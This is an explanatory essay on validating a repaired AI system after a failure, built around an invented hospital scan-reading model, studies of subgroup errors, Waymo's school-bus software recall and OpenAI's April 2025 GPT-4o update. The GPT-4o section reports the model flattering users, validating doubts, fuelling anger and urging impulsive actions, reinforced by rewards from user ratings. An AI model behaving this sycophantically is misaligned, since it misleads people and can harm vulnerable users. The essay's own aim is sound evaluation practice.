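# Validating an AI system after a failure: targeted tests under worst credible conditions

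## What validation after a failure has to show

Validation after a failure checks whether people can rely again on an AI system that failed in use and that its developers have since repaired. For example, a hospital might stop using a scan-reading program after it misses a tumour, or an operator of driverless cars might take its fleet off the road after a crash. Engineers change something and report the problem fixed, and someone else, perhaps a hospital board or a regulator, then has to decide whether it is. The evidence for that decision comes largely from tests, and the validation plan specifies which tests to run, under what conditions, and what counts as a pass.

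Engineers distinguish validation from verification. According to NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, engineers verify a product by comparing it with its written requirements, which answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" To validate it, they need typical users working in realistic conditions, because the question is then "Was the right end product realized?" A product can pass one and fail the other. For such products, the companion chapter, *Product Validation*, mainly advises working out early, with the users, how and where they will operate the product.

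An AI system can easily meet its written requirement without meeting its users' needs. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that no programmer writes the decision rules of a machine-learning model. An algorithm derives them from data, and people often cannot read the result. The written requirement for such a model therefore tends to be only a score on a set of examples, and a model can reach that score while still serving some of its users badly.

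A validation result also holds only for a particular use. According to SEBoK's *System Validation*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, the purpose of validation is to gain confidence that a system can do its intended job under specific operational conditions. Validating an AI scan reader in one hospital does not show that it will work in another hospital with different machines.

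### An invented hospital

All the later calculations use an invented hospital where a model reads 100,000 scans a year. Of these, 2,000 (2%) come from portable machines that staff wheel to patients who cannot easily be moved. The model made errors on 1% of the ordinary scans and 20% of the portable ones. Portable scans are so few that errors on them had little effect on the overall score, and nobody noticed the 20% error rate until a patient's diagnosis was missed on a portable scan and the hospital checked its records. The developer has now repaired the model, and the hospital must decide whether its doctors can rely on it again.

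### Failure, cause and the other terms

People easily confuse a failure, which is an event, with its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and an error is an incorrect part of the system's state. A fault produces an error when it is activated, and the system fails if that error makes the service users receive depart from correct service. A fault can also lie dormant for years without doing harm.

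In the hospital, the failure was the missed diagnosis, but identifying the fault that caused it is a matter of judgement. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, name inadequate training data, biases in the dataset and limits of the model's architecture as reasons why AI systems in radiology miss critical conditions. Each of these needs a different repair. If the engineers add portable scans to the training data when the real problem is that the model cannot use such faint images, the failures will continue. The people who validate the system therefore have to test its output for failures, however convincing the explanation of the fault is.

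There may be no broken part to find. Avižienis and colleagues say a system can fail because its service departs from the specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, similarly covers hazards from systems that are free of ordinary malfunctions. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software still fails to perceive the road correctly. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and expressly includes functions that use machine learning. It acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, so the dispute is partly about terminology. Either way, engineers can check every component of the hospital's model against its design, find nothing wrong, and still have a model that misreads one portable scan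 in five.

A triggering condition is a feature of the system's situation that sets off such a weakness. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from a standards association for vehicle development and testing, describes triggering conditions as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction, possibly leading to a hazardous event. They need not be physical. ISO includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver believing that a driving function is on when it is off. In the hospital, as far as anyone knows at first, the triggering condition is that the scan came from a portable machine.

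The failure class is the set of situations in which the system could fail for the same reason as in the incident, or with the same harmful result. For now, the hospital can treat all portable scans as the class, though a closer look may show that it is wider or narrower. The class error rate is the share of cases in the class that the system gets wrong. Even before the repair, the model reads four out of five portable scans correctly, so the rate here is 20%.

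How much harm a failure class does depends on how often its situations arise. The operating profile describes the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. The idea comes from software engineering, where *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's "operational profile" as its inputs and their relative frequencies. The hospital's profile, at its coarsest, is 98% ordinary scans and 2% portable ones. Because the profile depends on how the system is used, it can change while the model stays the same. If the hospital opens another intensive-care ward, the share of portable scans rises, and so does the number of misread scans.

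A regression is something the system did correctly before the repair and does wrongly after it. For example, if the old model read an ordinary chest scan correctly and the new model misreads it, that is a regression, even if the new model handles portable scans well.

Finally, reliance means that people or other systems depend on the system's output. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A short-staffed radiology department may depend on a model whether or not the model is dependable. Validation should show whether that dependence is justified. Their alternative definition is more useful for making a decision, because it describes a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A hospital can't demand zero errors from a model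 that reads scans, or from a radiologist, so someone has to set an acceptance criterion beforehand that specifies what error rate is acceptable, and for which errors.

### Why the first validation cannot simply be repeated

The hospital presumably tested the model before first using it. Repeating those tests would take little effort, but they would not cover the two things that have changed since.

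A failure in use is evidence against the tests that the system passed. It casts doubt on their coverage, which Avižienis and colleagues use to mean how well the situations in which a system is examined represent those it will meet in operation. A failure doesn't prove that coverage was poor, because a system with an accepted error rate of 1% is expected to fail sometimes. The missed diagnosis alone could have been one of those expected failures, but the hospital's 20% error rate on portable scans is too high to explain that way. The original test set may have held no portable scans, or too few to reveal the problem, or the hospital may have bought its portable machines after the test. Knowing which matters, because whatever let this weakness through may have let others through as well.

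The other change is the repair. In NASA's scheme, engineers verify a design once, however many units they build from it, unless the design changes. If a correction alters the product, they may have to plan and carry out the verification again. Avižienis and colleagues note the reason, long known in software, that removing one fault may introduce another. This risk is harder to contain in machine learning. A programmer who corrects a conventional program can often point to the lines that changed, but retraining a model adjusts its internal weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that even a more accurate revised model may get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right.

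A long record of good service before the failure is a reason to expect that the repaired model will do well on ordinary scans, but it cannot replace a test of whether it does. The simplest of Musa and Ackerman's models of software reliability has a constant failure rate and applies when both the program and its operational profile stay the same, so it does not apply once a repair has changed the program. Their two other models can use the earlier record after a correction, but they assume that corrections lower the failure rate on average. That assumption is often reasonable when engineers debug a program one fault at a time, but whether retraining has lowered the failure rate is close to what the hospital is trying to find out. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, whose makers intend each release to outperform the last, but whether a release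 does so still has to be measured.

### The three claims

A validation after a failure has to show that the failure class is repaired, that nothing else that matters has broken, and that both hold under the worst credible conditions.

The claim that the class is repaired is stronger than the claim that the incident no longer happens. It concerns the class error rate on all portable scans, including those no one has taken yet. If the new model reads the fatal scan correctly, the hospital has learned about only one scan, which the engineers may well have used in the repair. Testing the claim requires held-out variants, which are new cases from the class that nobody used in the repair.

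The claim that nothing else that matters has broken is a claim about regressions. NASA recommends regression testing, in which engineers rerun acceptance tests that the product passed before. This is the natural starting point, but the old tests can only reveal damage in the areas they cover, and the incident has just cast doubt on their coverage. When a system contains several models, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call for testers to examine the retrained model by itself and then check that it has not upset the behaviour of the others. They report that in practice teams may retest the entire system after changing one part, which is slow and costly, and they knew of no published method that does better for systems of this kind. The claim is limited to damage that matters because almost any retraining will change some answers. A few regressions on scans where the mistake is harmless may be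 acceptable in return for the repair, but even one kind of regression that hides a collapsed lung may not be. Musa and Ackerman sort failures into classes of severity. The sorting has to come before the tests, or people will be tempted to call whatever went wrong unimportant.

The last claim concerns the test conditions, which should be the worst credible ones. These are the harshest combination of circumstances that one can reasonably expect in the intended use, not the harshest imaginable. For the hospital, that might mean a portable scan of a restless patient, taken at night, with tubes and wires across the image. A targeted stress test runs a case from the failure class under these conditions. This goes beyond the usual meaning of validation. NASA, for example, uses "validation" for testing in the expected environment and "qualification" for testing at the worst-case extremes. After a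 failure there is good reason to combine the two, because the incident has shown that a situation at the edge of the expected environment can do real harm. A repair that works only on clear, well-positioned portable scans would leave the sickest patients no better off.

A system that succeeds under the harshest conditions may still fail under milder ones, because performance need not decline smoothly as conditions get worse. Musa and Ackerman point out that in software, an input that runs correctly may differ from one that does not by a single bit among thousands. The validation plan therefore has to keep some tests for ordinary cases.

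### The order of the work

The operator first restricts or suspends the system so that nobody depends on it where it is in doubt. Engineers diagnose the failure and define the failure class it belongs to. The planners set the worst credible conditions and the acceptance criterion, and divide the available tests between the failure class and everything else. Testers run the tests, and the team records in a validation report what it claimed, tested and found, and what remains uncertain. If the people responsible then decide to rely on the system again, the operator returns it to use in stages and watches for the failure to recur.

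Most of these steps have precedents in engineering practice. Avižienis and colleagues describe maintenance in which staff first isolate a fault with a workaround or a patch and remove it properly later. The published edition of the car standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), starts with identifying hazards and triggering conditions, continues with modifications and tests, and ends with activities during operation. Its measures for improving safety include functional restrictions as well as system modification. The hospital could impose such a restriction at once by keeping the model for ordinary scans and sending every portable scan to a radiologist. While that restriction is in place, the hospital doesn't need to make any claim about how the model reads portable scans.

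In practice, these steps don't always run in order, because tests fail. When testers get an unexpected result, NASA instructs them to stop, document the discrepancy and determine whether the product or the way the test was run caused it. If the test was at fault, the team corrects it and runs it again. Otherwise, the engineers change the product, and their changes need validating too.

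## Why aggregate accuracy cannot show that the failure is repaired

Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct results over a whole test set, with all kinds of cases pooled. It is the easiest figure to obtain after a repair, because the developer can rerun an existing test set. But it can rise even if the system fails as often as before on the kind of case the repair was meant to fix.

### Shares and error rates

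Overall error is a weighted sum. For each kind of case, one multiplies its share of all cases by the error rate on it, and then adds the results:

overall error = (share of kind 1 × error rate on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × error rate on kind 2) + …

For the hospital's original model, ordinary scans contribute 0.98 percentage points (98% × 1%) to the overall error rate, and portable scans contribute 0.40 (2% × 20%). The overall error rate is 1.38%, so aggregate accuracy is 98.62%. Portable scans account for fewer than a third of the model's errors, despite their 20% error rate.

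Suppose the developer retrains the model in two ways. The first halves the error rate on ordinary scans but leaves the error rate on portable scans unchanged. The second cuts the error rate on portable scans to 0.5% and changes nothing else.

| Model | Error on ordinary scans | Error on portable scans | Misread scans a year | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 20% | 1,380 | 98.62% |
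| Retrained, fault remains | 0.5% | 20% | 890 | 99.11% |
| Retrained, fault repaired | 1% | 0.5% | 990 | 99.01% |

A hospital that chose by aggregate accuracy would pick the unrepaired model. Fixing every error on portable scans would raise the score by only 0.40 percentage points, the same gain as cutting the error rate on ordinary scans from 1% to about 0.6%.

The hospital cannot work out the error rate on portable scans from the overall error rate. The repaired model's overall error rate of 0.99% is consistent with a portable error rate of 49.5%, if all its mistakes were on portable scans, or 0%, if none were. For the overall rate alone to guarantee a portable error rate below 1%, the model would have to make fewer than 20 mistakes in 100,000 scans.

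The ranking also depends on the operating profile. If portable scans rose from 2% to more than 2.5% of the total, the repaired model would have the higher aggregate accuracy.

All of this assumes that the hospital knows the true error rates, which in practice it has to estimate from a test. A random sample of 1,000 scans contains about 20 portable ones. If the repaired model reads all 20 correctly, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate on portable scans is below about 14%. A model with a 14% error rate on portable scans would have about a 5% chance of reading all 20 correctly, and in use it would misread about 280 of them a year. The overall score from such a sample is also unreliable. The original model would make about 14 mistakes and the repaired model about 10, but each count commonly varies by three or four by chance.

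### The same reversal in real models

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured this effect in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained image models to tell whether celebrities had blond or dark hair, and divided the pictures into four groups by hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, produced a model with 95.8% accuracy on average and 37.8% on its worst group. A method that instead minimised the error on the worst group produced a model with 93.5% accuracy on average and 86.7% on its worst group. Someone comparing only the averages would have chosen the first model for its 2.3-point lead and missed that the second was almost 49 points more accurate on the worst group.

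Both of those models were trained with a strong penalty that kept them from fitting the training pictures perfectly. With only the standard, weaker penalty, the worst-group method classified every training picture correctly, but only 41.1% of new pictures from the worst group. Ordinary training did equally badly. So even when a repair aimed at the failure class succeeds on every training case, engineers still need to test it on held-out variants.

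Sagawa and colleagues knew in advance which groups to compare, but often nobody does. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called it hidden stratification when data contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse. They examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

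The team then scored collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain separately. They used AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed it.

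In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, but a hospital that wants help finding new cases will mostly be looking for lungs without one. The aggregate therefore weighted the error rates in proportions that did not match the intended use. An aggregate with weights from the wrong operating profile is misleading even if the sum is calculated correctly.

Rarity and subtlety did matter in another of their tests. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, but the difference was statistically significant.

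Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subsets. Experts can list and label them beforehand, but they may leave one out. A reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. An algorithm can group cases that the model processes similarly and flag any group with many errors. On the chest X-rays, the algorithm came close to separating the cases with drains from those without. Drains appeared in 84% of the low-error group and 17% of the high-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, it separated little of interest.

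The hospital is lucky that its records show which machine took each scan. Work from 2026 still treats missing records as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding subgroups because the records that would define them are often incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing test results by recorded attributes cannot reveal a weakness caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs don't record.

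Sometimes the attribute that would reveal a failure is available, but nobody thinks to check it. For *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, researchers pooled retinal photographs from several collections and trained programs to recognise seven categories. The simpler programs reached accuracies of up to 93.5%. The researchers then found that every image of diabetic retinopathy had come from a collection with wider images, and that image width alone separated that disease from the other categories in 11,221 of 11,223 images. A program could therefore have achieved much of its accuracy without learning anything about eyes, so the researchers rebuilt the test set.

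### Models with equal scores

Retraining adds a further problem, since two models with the same aggregate accuracy can have different weaknesses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary held-out data. The model the engineers get can depend on the random numbers that start the training.

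One experiment compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in the starting values of their parameters. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times larger. A classifier's standard score gave little indication of how it would do on the corrupted images.

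Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. They again differed only in their random start, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar set had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, but a statistical test indicated that its smaller size did not easily explain the extra variation.

For the hospital, this means a validation result applies only to the model the testers examined. If the developer retrains the model with the same recipe, the new version may have a different error rate on portable scans even if its aggregate accuracy is the same.

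### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In all these cases, the average hid a failure by mixing it with successes. In 2025 OpenAI released a chatbot update with a kind of failure that could raise some of its scores.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

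OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test material, on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. However, some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

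None of the evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI relied on the measurements over its testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that a launch review like this involves hundreds of signals, and argues that having so many makes it easy to think they cover everything.

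The A/B test was poor at detecting the failure because people like being agreed with. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. A study of 11 leading models, published in *Science* in March 2026, supports that explanation. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, and participants preferred models that affirmed them (The Decoder, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*). According to the study, the feature that causes harm also drives engagement (cited in WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study*, 2026).

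The same preference had also influenced training, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

The weighted sum can reveal a failure only if the scoring counts it as one. A satisfied user in the A/B test counted in the update's favour even if the model had just endorsed a bad decision. Breaking the ratings down by topic would have helped little, and OpenAI needed a different measurement, because the ratings were likely to be high where the failure was worst.

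By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other figures looked good.

OpenAI's rollback undid the latest change but left people using an earlier version that had the same fault to a lesser degree. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding.

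### Whether the new tests worked

The first detailed results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the next major model. GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, and the main GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new model should do well on a similar evaluation. The real-traffic figures therefore deserve more weight, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

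Narrower tests soon revealed a serious weakness in the improved model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one test set for conversations in which users show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and another for unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 27.3% of the mental-health cases and 50.7% of the dependence cases. An update in October raised these figures to 92.6% and 97.6%.

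OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low August scores. It warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. But the evaluation on which GPT-5 did so well had not revealed these failures. A general test would not have helped to judge the October update either. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%.

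*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, found real but uneven improvement. It ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who held conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, after weighting for severity, but GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Through the API, the connection for programmers that most evaluators test, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in the chat interface. The two models directed users to outside help at similar overall rates but at different points in the conversation, a difference that a single average for each model would not show.

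Later models do better still, though not equally on every behaviour. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o endorsed users' delusions at a rate of 36.7% and GPT-5.4 at 1.2%. The rate of positive affirmation fell much less, from 88.6% to 61.7%. Some affirmation is harmless, so that rate did not need to fall as far. But a combined sycophancy score would hide the difference between a near-complete repair and a partial one. The test conversations came from only 18 users, and Stanford University cautions on its page about the study that a good result does not show a model to be clinically safe. It also reports there that delusional behaviour in GPT-5.4 became more common as the conversation it was given grew longer.

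A different form of the failure was still frequent in GPT-5. Garattoni's *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes* describes a test in which researchers in Zurich planted small errors in 504 maths problems. GPT-5 went along with the errors 29% of the time, the lowest rate of any model they tested.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) shows why testers should score different kinds of conversation separately. It compared matched conversations in which the user was either only distressed or also delusional. In the later, more serious part of the conversations, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, averaged 37.2% on the paper's measure of safety interventions when the user was only distressed and 8.3% when the user was also delusional. An equal mix of the two would average about 23%, which describes neither situation. GPT-5.5 intervened more often when delusion was present, so testers cannot assume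 the direction of the effect without testing each model.

OpenAI had retired GPT-4o by October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The company said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

The evidence that the behaviour has become less common is good, because both OpenAI and outside researchers found a decline. It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the new evaluations, because OpenAI changed its training at the same time. The company added the sycophancy evaluations to stop bad updates before release, but none of these results shows one doing so. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent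 verification. Outside tests have since filled part of that gap, but they can only examine models that OpenAI has already released.

### What the aggregate is good for

The hospital should still measure aggregate accuracy because, if the test scans match the operating profile, it estimates the total number of mistakes the model will make. A test of portable scans alone cannot do this. The unrepaired model in the table makes fewer mistakes overall, misreading 890 scans a year compared with 990 for the repaired model. If every mistake did the same harm, that would be a good argument for using the unrepaired model.

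To choose the repaired model, the hospital has to say why mistakes on portable scans matter more. It could weight mistakes on each kind of scan by the average harm they do. The repaired model is then better if a mistake on a portable scan does at least about a quarter more harm than one on an ordinary scan. That may well be true, because portable scans are used for patients too ill to be moved. The hospital may also decide that no group of patients should face a one-in-five error rate, whatever the total.

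Aggregate accuracy can also reveal broad damage from the repair. Suppose retraining fixes the fault on portable scans but doubles the error rate on ordinary scans to 2%. The hospital would avoid 390 mistakes a year on portable scans but make 980 more on ordinary ones. A test made up only of portable scans would not detect the added mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 scans would probably suggest a problem, with about 20 mistakes instead of the 14 expected from the original model. Such a sample can detect widespread damage even if nobody predicted where it would occur.

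Replacing the average with the worst subgroup's score would bring its own errors, because small groups give noisy results. If 20 subgroups of 20 scans each all had a true error rate of 5%, at least one would show an error rate of 15% or more by chance about four times in five. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition models across skin types, some of the variation between the models looked systematic, but much of it was consistent with sampling noise. The hospital avoids most of this problem if it names portable scans as the class before testing and collects enough of them.

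The hospital therefore needs separate acceptance criteria for the class error rate and for performance across the whole operating profile, so that a gain on one cannot make up for a failure on the other. The class error rate is also an average, over every kind of portable scan, so good results on portable chest scans can hide poor results on portable abdominal scans. Whether the class error rate reveals such a weakness depends on how the hospital defines the class.

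## From one incident to a failure class

The hospital knows about one missed diagnosis and a 20% error rate on portable scans. The model receives each image without the "portable" label in the hospital's records, so something about the images themselves must make it fail, and other scans may share that property. Engineers can't know which scans to test until they identify it.

### Drawing the class step by step

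The engineers first try to reproduce the incident by giving the original model the same image file, with the same software version and settings. If the model reads the scan correctly, the fault may lie elsewhere, perhaps in a program that compressed the image on its way from the ward. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that it works. If it fails on 10% of runs, there is about a 35% chance that ten runs will all succeed. Engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

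Next they look for the triggering conditions by changing one feature at a time. Unlike ordinary scans, portable scans are often taken with the patient lying flat, and they are fainter and may show tubes crossing the chest. The engineers can brighten the failed image, mask the tubes, or find a scan of the same patient sitting up, and see which change makes the failure disappear. They should also add one suspect feature at a time to a scan that the model reads correctly, because this can give a different result. If the failure occurs only when the patient is flat and the image is faint, removing either condition prevents it, but adding just one to a good scan doesn't cause it. Six features give six single additions, 15 pairs, and 64 combinations in all, so engineers usually test each feature alone and only the most likely pairs.

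Suppose the patient's position turns out to matter most. The engineers might then suspect that the training data included too few patients lying flat, since air and fluid in the chest settle differently when a patient lies down. They chose this explanation because it fits the scans they have already examined, so they have to test it by predicting the results on scans they have not yet examined. If they are right, the model should do well on portable scans of patients sitting up and badly on ordinary scans of patients lying flat.

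The hospital checks a year of records from before the repair:

| Kind of scan | Scans a year | Misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, lying flat | 800 | 352 | 44% |
| Portable, sitting up | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |
| Ordinary, lying flat | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Ordinary, any other position | 97,500 | 780 | 0.8% |

The prediction about ordinary scans holds, which adds 500 previously unsuspected scans to the class. The prediction about portable scans holds only partly. An error rate of 4% is far below 44%, but it is still five times the rate on most ordinary scans, so position cannot be the whole explanation. Narrowing the class to patients lying flat would drop a group that still has a problem, so the hospital keeps all 2,000 portable scans in the class and tests ordinary scans of patients lying flat as a separate group.

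An obvious flaw in the training data may have little to do with a model's failures. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, added random noise to 30% of the training images in four categories. Removing all the noisy images and retraining fixed few of the model's mistakes in those categories. A method that estimated how much each training image contributed to the mistakes picked few of the noisy images. It mostly picked others, many of them ambiguous pictures from different categories, and removing those worked better.

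### Observed and unobserved failures

Tanno and colleagues also give a formal definition of what a repair has to cover. They call the set of failures that users have collected F, and the set of failures that nobody has yet observed F_U. Each set divides into M types that do not overlap:

F = F⁽¹⁾ ∪ F⁽²⁾ ∪ … ∪ F⁽ᴹ⁾

F_U = F_U⁽¹⁾ ∪ F_U⁽²⁾ ∪ … ∪ F_U⁽ᴹ⁾

If type 1 is the failure on portable scans, F⁽¹⁾ contains the 400 misread scans in the hospital's records, and F_U⁽¹⁾ contains the portable scans that the old model would misread in future. A repair generalises if engineers make it using only F⁽¹⁾ and the repaired model also reads the scans in F_U⁽¹⁾ correctly. It is efficient if they need only a few observed failures to make it generalise. The repaired model must also keep a given level of accuracy on a separate set of benchmark cases, which corresponds to the claim that nothing else that matters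 has broken.

Nobody can test on failures that have not happened, so in their main experiments the researchers split the model's known failures in half, used one half to search for causes, and measured the repair on the other. The hospital can do the same with its 400 misread scans. However, two random halves of one collection closely resemble each other, while next year's scans may come from a new machine or a different ward. Success on the held-back half is therefore weaker evidence than success on newly collected scans.

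The definition also leaves the user to decide which failures are of the same type, which is the hardest decision. A real failure can have two causes and belong to two types, even though the mathematics is simpler when types do not overlap.

### Classes drawn by cause and by outcome

Engineers can define the class by cause, so that it includes every situation in which the suspected mechanism could operate, such as any scan of a patient lying flat. This lets them make precise predictions and can lead them to failures that no one has noticed, like those on the 500 ordinary scans. But if they have identified the wrong mechanism, or only one of several, they will concentrate their tests on the wrong cases and may pass an inadequate repair.

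The alternative is to define the class by harmful outcome. For the hospital, that could mean every missed urgent diagnosis in a patient too ill to be moved, whatever the reason. Testers can use this class even if nobody understands the failure. OpenAI's later test sets for delusion and emotional dependence took this approach, scoring the chatbot's response regardless of what in its training had produced it. But an outcome class mixes mechanisms, so the overall result can be good while one mechanism remains unrepaired, and engineers can't tell from a bad result what to fix.

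A validation plan needs tests chosen by the failure's cause, to check whether the repair did what its designers intended, and tests chosen by its outcome, to check whether that was enough.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had to repair a failure of this kind in 2025. US states generally require drivers to stop and wait while a school bus lets children on or off. The bus signals them to stop by flashing red lights and extending a stop sign on an arm.

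On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody supervising it came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, published this account when it opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

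Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in two cities. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May, the latest on 11 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Nobody was injured in any of these cases.

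Waymo described the defect in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software calculated that a car stopped for a bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could move off to clear the way. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. The failure was therefore a regression caused by the interaction between the old feature and the new prediction method.

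Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out. Waymo reported that it validated a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, Waymo said, staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. The release also included other improvements to driving around school buses, which the filing does not describe. On 10 December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

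The Austin district reported five more violations in November after Waymo had told it about software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The fix didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars without it, but that cannot explain violations after that date. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesman who said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December and that this citation came after the fix.

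The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. A Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the car drove past it. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Two days later, another Waymo car was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of these incidents.

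In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

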